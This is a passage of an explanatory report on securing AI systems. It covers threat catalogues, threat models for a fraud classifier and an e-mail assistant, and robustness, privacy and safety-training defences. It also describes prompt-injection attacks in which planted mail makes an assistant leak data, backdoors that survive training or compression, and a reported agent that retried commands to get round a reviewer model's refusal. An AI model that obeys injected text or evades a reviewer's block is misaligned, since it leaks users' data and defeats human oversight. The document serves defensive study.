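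Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, explains that the team laid the attacks out as paths and looked for "chokepoint" techniques, on which many paths depend. Direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of an agent's tools and changes to its configuration all recurred. A control at a chokepoint can interrupt several attacks, so it is a good use of a limited budget. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only four cases and security researchers discovered or demonstrated all of them. The pattern may therefore reflect what researchers look for as much as what criminals do.

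### What the OWASP lists are for

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its "Top 10" list of security risks in web applications. It also publishes similar lists for applications that use language models and, since December 2025, for agents. Each list describes common risks and ways to prevent them, and is short enough for a development team to read in an afternoon.

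OWASP's lists differ from ATLAS mainly in their point of view. ATLAS describes an attack step by step, which suits people who test systems or watch for intrusions. OWASP's lists also include design mistakes. The 2025 list for language models, for example, includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. This would be out of place in a catalogue of attackers' techniques, but a developer can correct it before an attack. The list for agents goes further into the risks of acting on someone's behalf, such as misuse of the agent's tools, identity and privileges.

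CyberDefenders recommend ATLAS for techniques and cases, and the NIST taxonomy and OWASP for vocabulary and framing risks. A developer of the e-mail assistant could use the OWASP lists when deciding what it may do, and a tester could then use ATLAS to plan attacks on it. The OWASP lists are less useful to the bank, because its classifier does not follow written instructions or use tools. OWASP ranks risks for applications in general, so a team still has to rank the risks to its own system.

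### A fraud classifier

The bank's classifier gives every card payment a score from 0 to 1, and the bank refuses or investigates payments that score above a threshold. Payment details come from shops and cardholders, who are outside the first trust boundary. The training data crosses a second, less obvious boundary, because the bank relies partly on customers' reports to identify past fraud, and some customers lie. The ratings below are illustrative, and a real bank would base them on its own losses.

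| Priority | Threat | Adversary and access | Likelihood and impact | Controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evasion: a fraudulent payment passes as normal | Criminals with stolen cards, who see only whether a payment succeeds | High likelihood; medium impact, because limits cap each loss | Payment limits, extra identity checks, review by investigators | Some fraud succeeds every day, and the bank budgets for it |
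| 2 | Poisoning: false reports mislead the next version of the model | Account holders working with criminals, who influence some labels | Medium likelihood; high impact, because the errors persist | Checks on reports before training; tests on confirmed cases | Slow tampering can look like a real change in customers' habits |
| 3 | Loss of availability: the classifier refuses many legitimate payments | Anyone who can corrupt the training data or cause a wave of false alarms | Low likelihood; high impact | An alert when refusals rise; simple backup rules | Customers face refusals until staff react |
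| 4 | Model extraction: outsiders learn how the classifier decides | Criminals with many cards and repeated attempts | Low likelihood; medium impact, because evasion becomes easier | Limits on attempts; no scores shown to outsiders | Patient criminals still learn roughly what passes |
| 5 | Privacy attack: someone learns about customers from the model | Staff or contractors who see detailed scores | Low likelihood; medium impact | Restricted access; less detailed output | People who need the scores for their work keep them |

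Evasion comes first because it happens constantly, and the bank can reduce it without improving the model at all. Suppose a stolen card lets a criminal attempt a payment worth v, the attempt succeeds with probability p, and a failed or successful attempt costs the criminal c, mostly the price of the card. The attempt is worth making only if

p × v > c

If a successful fraud earns £200 and each attempt costs £10, the criminal profits when more than 5% of attempts succeed. If the bank limits unusual payments to £50, the criminal needs more than 20% to succeed. Dalvi and colleagues use the same reasoning in their game between a spammer and a filter, where the spammer gains delivered mail instead of money. Criminals adapt as spammers do, so a success rate measured on last year's fraud will probably underestimate the rate the bank should expect.

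The classifier is also only one part of the bank's defence against fraud, and a criminal may instead trick a customer into making the payment. ATLAS is less useful for such methods. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* introduce a separate MITRE catalogue, the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), which describes fraudsters' tactics and techniques and gives fraud investigators and security staff a common structure for describing incidents.

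### An assistant that can send e-mail

The office assistant reads each incoming message, summarises it, looks up related messages in the mailbox and can reply in the user's name. The most important trust boundary is between the user's instructions and the text of incoming mail, and a language model cannot enforce it reliably. Outgoing replies also cross a trust boundary.

| Priority | Threat | Adversary and access | Likelihood and impact | Controls | Residual risk |
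|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indirect prompt injection: the assistant sends private mail to an outsider | Anyone who can e-mail the user | Medium likelihood; critical impact | The user's approval before sending; limits on recipients | Users may approve a message without reading it |
| 2 | Indirect prompt injection: the assistant deceives the user's contacts | Anyone who can e-mail the user | Medium likelihood; critical impact, because the attack can spread | Approval; limits on the number of messages | Recipients may act before anyone corrects the message |
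| 3 | Supply-chain attack: a compromised add-on misuses the assistant's permissions | A supplier, or someone who has tampered with its product | Low likelihood; critical impact | Few permissions for add-ons; checks on suppliers | Checks can miss hidden behaviour |
| 4 | Tampering with memory: a stranger's text affects later work | Anyone whose messages the assistant stores | Medium likelihood; high impact | Records of where stored text came from; expiry dates | Planted text may work until it expires |
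| 5 | Indirect prompt injection: a summary misleads the user | Anyone who can e-mail the user | High likelihood; medium impact | The original message shown beside the summary | Busy users may read only the summary |

The order here depends mostly on impact, whereas the bank's depended more on likelihood. The same success rate can therefore be tolerable for the bank and alarming for the assistant. If 1% of attacks succeed, a hundred fraudulent payments of £200 cost the bank £200 on average. If a hundred malicious messages reach the assistant and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and one success may expose years of correspondence. The true probability could be higher, since an attacker can learn from the failures.

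The two most serious threats arise because the assistant can send e-mail. If it could not, an attacker who falsified a summary would still have to rely on the user to act on it, and the rest of the mailbox would not leak unless another part of the system transmitted data. When the assistant can send, an attacker can reach it through incoming mail and extract data through its replies. Zenity lists sending e-mail as one of the ways an agent's tools can leak data through an action that looks legitimate. MITRE's OpenClaw report rates the maturity of this kind of data theft as "Realized", so the threat is not only theoretical.

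A company could respond by having the assistant write drafts for the user to send. The misleading summary would then move well up the list, and the assistant would save less time than intended. The company could also permit automatic replies only to colleagues, or only when the assistant has read nothing from outside the company. MITRE recommends measures of this kind under the names "Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions" and "Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data". These are decisions about what the system may do, and a company can make them more easily before it has promised customers a fully automatic assistant.

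### Do catalogues turn into checklists?

The percentage of ATLAS's 101 techniques for which a security team has listed a control is a poor measure of its defences. Trivial and disastrous techniques count equally, as do controls that work on one occasion and controls that work reliably. A team can also raise its score by dealing with the easy entries.

MITRE's experience with ATT&CK supports this objection. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense studied 144 detection rules for Windows and concluded that matching rules to techniques does not show how deep or good the detection is. A further study, of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, found that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in how well defences work in practice. Both studies concern ordinary computer systems, where defenders have had since 2013 to learn to use ATT&CK. Attacks on AI are newer and detection is less developed, so a similar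 coverage figure for ATLAS probably deserves less trust.

OpenClaw's threat model shows how a mapping can also go wrong in its details. Its maintainers assign all 22 threats to ATLAS entries, but they put unauthorised commands under "Erode AI Model Integrity", although such commands can damage a computer without changing the model. The mapping also uses none of the agent techniques that MITRE has added since September 2025. Someone who looked only at the mapping would see complete coverage but learn little about the agent's main dangers. The document is a draft, and its account of boundaries, controls and gaps is still useful.

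Defenders of the catalogues reply that teams without one do worse. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, found that without a shared vocabulary people often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise", and it suggests ATLAS as support for threat modelling. However, it put ATLAS in its "Assess" category, which is a weaker endorsement than advising every client to adopt it.

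Maturity levels and case studies give a team reasons to treat entries differently. If two techniques would do similar damage to the assistant, the one that criminals have already used should usually come first. The team can then use a case study to see what access the attack needed and check whether outsiders have that access to its own system. For instance, the $77 million loss at the tax authority is more relevant to a bank that verifies customers by their faces than to one that only scores payments.

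In the OpenClaw report, MITRE uses maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". That is reasonable when a team has nothing better, but it gives more weight to attacks that victims have noticed and disclosed. A bank may never learn that someone poisoned its training data, so a technique can remain "Demonstrated" in ATLAS while criminals are using it. Maturity also describes attacks in general, whereas the likelihood in a threat model concerns one system and the people who want something from it. The bank should trust its own fraud records over an ATLAS label when they disagree.

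A team gets more from ATLAS if it first diagrams its own system and chooses the harms that matter, then uses ATLAS to look for attacks it has missed. Some entries may not have an established mitigation. For three of the techniques in the OpenClaw report, including escape from the agent's confined environment to the host computer, MITRE listed the mitigation as "Still Under Investigation". Where a checklist would have nothing to tick, a company with a threat model can still record the risk, name the person who accepts it, or decide to run the agent on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

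## Defences built into the model

Most of the controls in the two threat models, such as payment limits and approval before sending, are outside the model. Developers can also make the model itself resist some attacks by changing how they train it or how it arrives at an answer. Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to mislead with altered inputs. Randomized smoothing adds a mathematical guarantee for small alterations, and differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one training record. Developers of language models rely largely on safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but provides no mathematical guarantee.

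### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that keep a model's average error small on examples as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small after an attacker has changed each example. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the idea, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated it as a general objective:

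min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and y for its correct label. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker may make any change δ to the input from the set S. The bracketed term is the loss after the most damaging permitted change, and E averages it over the data. Training minimises this average. If S permits no changes, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

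Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on an image and 5 after the worst permitted change to the image, while a second has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Adversarial training favours the second model because its loss after the change is lower, whereas ordinary training would favour the first.

In practice, the training program repeatedly searches within S for changes that raise the loss on a batch of examples, then adjusts the weights using the changed examples and their correct labels. If the search takes ten steps, each needing about as much computing as an ordinary training step, training takes about eleven times as much computing as usual. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network must be much larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. For models that accept several kinds of input, such as pictures and text together, Vassilev and colleagues warn that the computing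 required may become prohibitive as the number of combinations grows.

If the worst-case loss were close to zero on every example, no permitted change to those examples could fool the model. But nobody can compute the worst case exactly for a large network. The search may miss the most damaging change, so training reduces a loss that may be lower than the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues examined this gap by restarting their search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attackers using the same kind of information about the network would do little better, but acknowledged that isolated, much worse changes might exist.

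"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reported a model that classified 46% of small colour photographs correctly under the strongest attack in the paper. Later tests have supported this result, with the model classifying 44.04% correctly under a standard set of attacks developed afterwards. Many other defences of that period failed when researchers tested them against stronger attacks.

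### Measured robustness and its price

That second figure comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. The leaderboard showed these figures on 2 April 2026:

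| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' model | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Eighth-ranked model, a mixture of robust and ordinary networks | 95.23% | 68.06% |

The highest-ranked model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. Its developers trained it on 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 supplies only 50,000 training images. Attacks still change its answer from correct to wrong on about one in five of all test images. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, the top model on RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

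Robust accuracy is an upper estimate, because a better attack can only lower it. The second-ranked model scored 75.28% in the standard test, which would have put it first, but fell to 73.10% under an attack better suited to its design. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to submit such adaptive evaluations, so that developers do not build defences that work only against the standard attacks.

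Robustness reduces ordinary accuracy by more than the table suggests. The highest-ranked model is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinarily trained one, but it is also a larger network and was trained with the synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from four RobustBench rankings with ordinary ones. Where the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same network design was known, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 4 to 14 points, depending on the ranking. Compared with the best ordinary model of any design, the average gap was 7.7 to 29.5 points.

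The comparison within one design is the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, while the comparison with the best model shows how much accuracy a buyer gives up. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections, so differences in training methods may explain part of both gaps.

All these figures depend on S. A model trained against small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten models from the leaderboard, argues that measuring changes in several ways reveals worst-case failures that a single measure misses. For the bank's fraud classifier, S would have to contain the combinations of amount, shop and time that a criminal could realistically try, and these are not small changes to a legitimate payment. The bank could still train on simulated fraud, but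 the results would depend on how accurately it described what criminals can do.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier and attaches a guarantee to individual predictions, whereas adversarial training leaves a defender unable to tell whether a particular prediction is safe. To classify an image, the defender makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most frequent answer. The noise for each colour value is drawn separately from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

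Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than R can alter the result of the vote, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values, known as the ℓ2 distance. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then

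R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with the vote. Suppose there are only two answers and an attacker shifts the image by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps the old cloud. Cohen and colleagues showed that the winning answer loses the most probability when the boundary between the two answers is flat and at right angles to the shift. Its probability is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts a position on the curve back into a probability. In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers it from 90% to 75% at worst. A shift of 0.64 can lower it to 50%, at which point the vote may change.

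Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius these two probabilities alone can guarantee. For any perturbation larger than R, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer. The defender's own classifier may be robust beyond R, but proving it would take more information about that classifier. The guarantee covers only whether the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have a large certified radius.

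More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. With σ = 0.25, their classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 67%, and for 49% of the images its answer was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. Certifying a radius of 3 required raising σ to 1, which cut ordinary accuracy to 44%, and certified accuracy at that radius was 12%. Researchers have since extended the method by using a generative model to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier.

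The defence also requires more computation, because the defender has to estimate pA by running the classifier on many noisy copies. Suppose the classifier gives the same answer for all of 1,000 copies, and the defender accepts a 0.1% chance of issuing a wrong certificate. The defender can then conclude only that pA is at least 99.3%, which limits R to about 1.23 when σ = 0.5. Using 100,000 copies raises the limit to about 1.91, so a hundred times the computation increases the maximum radius by a little over half.

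Formal verification offers a guarantee without adding noise, by analysing a network's arithmetic to prove that no permitted change to an input can alter the answer. Vassilev and colleagues see potential in it for high-risk uses, but note that it needs heavy computation, struggles with large networks and supports a limited range of operations. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes one model trained for verification, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an ordinary accuracy of only 44.73%.

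### What a certified radius leaves out

A radius of 0.64 limits the combined change to all the colour values in an image, where each value runs from 0 to 1. An attacker who changed only one value could move it by up to 163 steps out of 255. If the attacker instead changed all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image equally, each could move by less than half a step.

Ordinary changes in a physical scene are far larger than the certified radius. If better lighting raises every pixel value by 0.05, the ℓ2 distance is about 19, thirty times that radius, though a person would see the same scene. Moving the camera slightly can also change most of the values. The guarantee covers neither image, even if the classifier would handle both correctly.

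Real attackers seldom restrict themselves to small changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. In the 100 samples they identified as adversarial, the attackers had made relatively simple edits to images instead of computing small changes. In the second half of 2020, an identity-checking service used by US state agencies found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people who wore masks or presented pictures of somebody else. A guarantee about nearly invisible changes would not have covered such attempts.

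Text poses a different problem because words are not separated by small numerical steps. A defender could count changed words instead, but the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. "Pay the invoice" and "Don't pay the invoice" differ by one word and require opposite actions, while a polite paraphrase of the first might share no words with it. A guarantee that a model's answer will stay the same when one word changes could therefore be harmful when the added word is "don't", and it would not cover the paraphrase.

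*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes research on guarantees for regions other than the ℓ2 ball, and negative results about smoothing. A better-shaped region would help only if somebody could define which changes don't alter the correct answer. A limit on pixel changes is a rough but usable definition for photographs. Nobody has an equally simple definition for all the ways of rewording a request.

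### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects training records rather than predictions. It requires that a training procedure produce nearly the same range of results whether or not any one record is in the data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the randomised training procedure, and O any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every O,

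P[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in O] + δ

In differential privacy, ε and δ have different meanings than in research on altered images. Here ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection. Vassilev and colleagues describe δ as the probability that information leaks by accident. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much any one record can change the weights at each training step and then adding random noise.

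The definition directly limits membership inference. Treat "the attacker's test flags this person" as the set of results O. Its probability when the record was in the data is the test's true positive rate, and its probability when the record was absent is the false positive rate. Therefore

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives can identify at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, of the people in the training data. This limit holds for any attack method and any amount of computing power. For a model trained on hospital records, a test applied to 1,000 patients in the data and 1,000 people outside it would flag about 10 of the outsiders and at most about 27 of the patients.

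A flag can still raise the attacker's confidence that someone was a patient from 50% to about 73%, because up to 27 of the 37 people flagged in that balanced group were patients. The defence protects patients in that nearly all of them escape detection, and each can plausibly deny having been in the data.

The budget also has to cover everything a person contributed. If the hospital stores three visits as three records, the guarantee for the patient uses 3ε, and the limit rises from 2.7% to about 20%. Training two models on the same records with ε = 1 each gives a total ε of 2 and a limit of about 7.4%. Analysing the finished model does not weaken the guarantee, which also covers anything computed from the model.

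Differential privacy also limits data reconstruction, but it does not protect the model from extraction. It also does not reliably hide facts about a group, such as the share of patients with a disease, because those facts do not depend on any one record. Limiting the effect of each record protects privacy and also gives some protection against poisoning, but this protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. The attack on SpamBayes used 1% of the training messages, or 100 in a set of 10,000. With ε = 1 for each message, the factor in the guarantee becomes e¹⁰⁰, which is so large that the guarantee no longer limits the attack.

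The noise that protects records can make the model less accurate, so organisations often choose large privacy budgets. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release. At that value e^ε is about 330 million, so the calculation above guarantees almost no protection against a membership test. The actual leakage may be much smaller, because the analysis assumes the worst case and is often loose. Vassilev and colleagues recommend a privacy audit, in which testers plant distinctive artificial records in the training data and measure how well an attack detects them. An audit can show that a model leaks more than its developers claimed, but it cannot rule out further leakage under a stronger attack, so the proof is still needed.

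### Safety training of language models

A large language model may learn from text that includes instructions for fraud or violence. Developers then train the model further on sample answers written by people and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. This safety training makes the model more likely to help with ordinary requests and to refuse harmful ones. Developers may also include known attempts to get round the refusals in this training, which resembles adversarial training. To resist indirect prompt injection, they train models to give the developer's and the user's instructions priority over text from elsewhere.

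Safety training lacks a definition of the attacks it must withstand. In adversarial training on images, the set S describes every permitted change, even though the search may miss the worst one. A user can put a request to a chatbot in any language, at almost any length and over many turns of conversation, and no one has a usable description of all the versions that the model should refuse. Developers train on a sample of these and hope that the model will refuse the rest too.

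Tests provide weaker evidence than a certificate. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test. If future requests resemble those in the test, its developers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker also chooses requests unlike those in the test and learns from each refusal, so the true chance may be higher.

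In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues concluded from recent evaluations that current models remained "highly vulnerable" to direct prompt injection, despite a growing number of proposed defences. They also warned that evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could achieve, and that an assessment can become outdated when somebody discovers a new attack or the developer improves the model's abilities. They found that no current mitigation offered full protection against indirect injection, and David C reached a similar conclusion in December 2025.

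Safety training can also fail because it changes how likely a model is to use harmful knowledge but may not remove that knowledge. Developers have tried to remove it after training, a process called unlearning, but researchers have extracted supposedly unlearned information. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model does not learn it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, however, the resulting model may generalise less well and be worse at recognising harmful content.

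A defence built into a model may not survive changes to that model. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, so that it can run on a phone. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can prepare a model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once compressed. They also report that some backdoors survive safety training. A company that adapts or compresses a supplier's model therefore needs to test the version it will use.

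Safety training still has value because a refusal stops people who make a harmful request on impulse and give up easily, and it needs no extra software around the model. SmoothLLM, a method inspired by randomized smoothing, adds some resistance to attacks by running the model on several randomly altered copies of a request and combining the outputs. The extra runs require more computation, and the answers may be worse. Filters on inputs and outputs can catch some of what the model lets through, though they may share its weaknesses.

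### Trade-offs

Vassilev and colleagues argue that it may be impossible for one system to maximise accuracy, robustness, privacy, fairness and explainability together. Spam filtering shows how accuracy and robustness can conflict. Many innocent words are weak evidence that a message is legitimate, and together they make a filter more accurate on ordinary mail. A spammer can easily add those words, so a robust filter has to give them less weight and will make more mistakes on ordinary mail.

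Privacy can conflict with fairness. Differential privacy limits how much each record can influence the model, which can make it harder for the model to learn about groups with few records. A hospital model might therefore lose much more accuracy for patients with a rare condition than for patients overall, and its average accuracy would hide the difference.

Vassilev and colleagues suggest comparing systems by Pareto optimality. A system is inefficient if another does better in one respect and no worse in any other. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the fifth-ranked model has an accuracy of 93.25% on ordinary images and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. It is inefficient because the highest-ranked model exceeds both figures. The highest-ranked model is more robust than the eighth-ranked model but less accurate on ordinary images, so neither is better in both respects. Choosing between them depends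 on how often attacks occur and how harmful each kind of error is.

A simple calculation shows how the choice works. Let q be the share of inputs that attackers alter, and suppose that all errors cost the same and all attacks are as strong as those in the leaderboard's test. The highest-ranked model makes fewer errors than the leaderboard's ordinary one if

q × 73.71 > (1 − q) × 1.10

which is true when q exceeds about 1.5%. Bunzel gives 99.5% as the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. If that model also fails completely under attack, q must exceed about 7.3% before the robust model is the better choice. If one successful attack costs as much as a hundred ordinary errors, on the other hand, robustness pays at a much lower rate of attack.

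Researchers disagree about whether the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis which concluded that it is, and other work which argued that a better definition of robustness could reconcile them. On the leaderboard, accuracy on both unaltered and adversarial images has risen substantially since Mądry and colleagues' model, and the eighth-ranked entry is more accurate on unaltered images than the leaderboard's ordinary model. Developers can therefore improve both by using more data and larger networks, but Bunzel's comparisons suggest that an ordinary model developed with similar effort is still more accurate on unaltered images.

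### What the theoretical limits imply

Some of the obstacles may be mathematical. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly. A developer who claims to have a reliable detector should therefore expect tests as demanding as those for a robust classifier. Another result shows that a detector cannot always recognise inputs from outside the training distribution when they overlap with those inside it.

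Two further results concern language models. The first is that model-based detection cannot prevent every impermissible output. According to the second, if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompts can trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Complete elimination is a very demanding standard, because language models normally give every possible next token some probability.

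Given these results, a developer cannot truthfully say that safety training has made a language model immune to adversarial prompts if the model only produces the unwanted text less often. An organisation also cannot treat a clean test report as proof that no successful attack exists. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that organisations may need measures beyond adversarial testing when a model has dangerous capabilities or when they trust it with important decisions.

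Defences can still differ in strength under these results, because a proof that a harmful prompt exists does not establish how many attempts an attacker will need to find it. Similarly, every combination lock can be opened with the right combination, so its security depends on how long a thief needs to find it. Language models are somewhat less secure than this comparison suggests, because an attacker may be able to use a model's answers to improve the next attempt, while a thief cannot tell whether a wrong combination was nearly right. Attackers can also share a prompt that works. Developers therefore have to measure the effort an attack takes, because they cannot infer it from the theory.

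Attackers also face theoretical limits. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker cannot extract an exact copy of a model through queries, and that even building one that behaves identically is computationally prohibitive in general. Attackers have still obtained useful approximations and learned some internal details of commercial language models. Imperfect defences can likewise be useful.

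The limits are also compatible with the guarantees described earlier, which are narrower. Randomized smoothing can certify one prediction against small changes to the input, and differential privacy can cap what a model reveals about one record. Neither method guarantees that a system will behave well on every input, which is the kind of guarantee the impossibility results put in doubt.

The value of an imperfect defence depends on the system. If criminals need 5% of their card fraud attempts against the bank to succeed to make a profit, a defence that lowers their success rate from 8% to 4% would make the fraud unprofitable. The e-mail assistant has no comparable threshold, because a single successful attack may do serious harm. Its developers should therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and decide in advance what it will be able to do when that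 happens.

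## Controls placed around the model

If a developer assumes that the e-mail assistant's model will sometimes obey a stranger, they have to rely on the software around the model, which controls what it can read and do. Some controls make an attack less likely to succeed, such as a filter that scans incoming mail. Others limit the damage when an attack succeeds, such as a rule that the assistant may reply only to the sender. In an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues for putting most of the effort into limiting damage.

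### Why the NCSC expects prompt injection to last

Engineers can fix SQL injection and related flaws, such as cross-site scripting (where an attacker's text runs as code in a visitor's browser), by keeping instructions and data separate. This fix is not available for a language model because it reads both as one sequence of tokens.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them. For example, a stranger who cannot open a user's mailbox can write to an assistant that has access to it. Ordinary software can avoid this problem by checking whose authority is behind each request. A language model cannot do so reliably, and David C calls it "inherently confusable".

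Developers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. When a model processes text from someone, David C recommends reducing its privileges to that person's level. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, and Baibhav Bista. No company would let a stranger search an employee's mailbox, so a model reading a stranger's message should not be able to search that mailbox freely either. David C suggests that a product may be a poor use of a language model if it cannot work under such limits and its owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

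The argument does not rule out a future design that separates instructions from data, and it includes no estimate of how often attacks succeed. But at least one leading developer, OpenAI, shares the conclusion. It admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

David C also fears that companies will repeat with language models the mistake many made with SQL databases. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on these databases but few had protected them, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of application in the same way. The damage may also be harder to undo, because websites could adopt a standard fix for SQL injection, whereas each company with an assistant has to work out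 which permissions its own product can do without.

### One request through the e-mail assistant

Suppose a supplier e-mails to ask about delivery dates, and the user tells the assistant to use recent e-mails to reply with the information the supplier wants. An attacker has taken over the supplier's account and added text to the message to make the assistant include a confidential price list.

The message first reaches an input filter. The simplest filters look for known phrases, and others use a trained classifier. When a filter finds something suspicious, the software can reject the message, remove part of it or alert an operator. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A classifier handles rewording better, but it is also a learned model, so attackers can look for inputs it misclassifies.

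The software around the model can mark text from outside sources, such as a supplier, as untrusted before passing it to the model. Microsoft calls its version "spotlighting". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Microsoft combines it with stricter standing instructions and a detection service. Marking takes little effort, and David C cites Microsoft's finding that it makes prompt injection harder. It cannot guarantee that an injection will fail, because the model processes the marks as tokens, like the rest of its input, and may give them too little weight.

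Permissions are the first control in this sequence that works even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. For this request, the assistant needs to search the user's correspondence with the supplier and write one reply, but not to read other folders, delete messages or write to anyone else. If the mailbox holds 40,000 messages and 60 of them are to or from the supplier, ordinary code can limit the search to those 60. The assistant then cannot read the price list unless the user has already sent it to the supplier.

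Security specialists call this least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers never give an agent more access than its user has, and that they restrict it further as far as they can. The developer can also divide the work between two models and give no tools to the one that reads the supplier's message.

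An output filter examines the assistant's draft reply. Code can confirm that the recipient is the supplier, strip invisible characters, and block unexpected links and attachments. Deciding whether a sentence reveals something confidential takes judgement, so some developers have a second model review the first one's proposed actions. With its Claude Opus 5.5 model, Anthropic added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, as Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports.

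OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, uses a second model to review certain commands. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the model, describes a test of what agents do after the reviewer refuses a command. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A reviewer that occasionally makes mistakes offers less protection if an agent can keep submitting variations until one passes, so the software should stop the task after a few refusals.

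The user then sees the draft and approves or rejects it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to be a fairly light burden at a desktop computer, because the user asked for the reply and expects to check it, but a much heavier one with a voice assistant. They warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a vigilant user may miss data concealed in a message. They also argue against exempting e-mail to colleagues, because even if the data stays inside the company, an attacker might use the assistant to ask a colleague to approve a dangerous change or ignore a security alert.

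User approval is more dependable when the mail software requires it than when the model decides whether to ask. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to seek the user's approval. It tested the policy on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, which were not specifically tests of prompt injection. With the policy, the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, whose rate of data leaks was slightly higher with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%). A model that misjudges a situation may also misjudge whether to ask about it, but approval does not depend on the model's judgement if the software sends nothing until the user presses a button.

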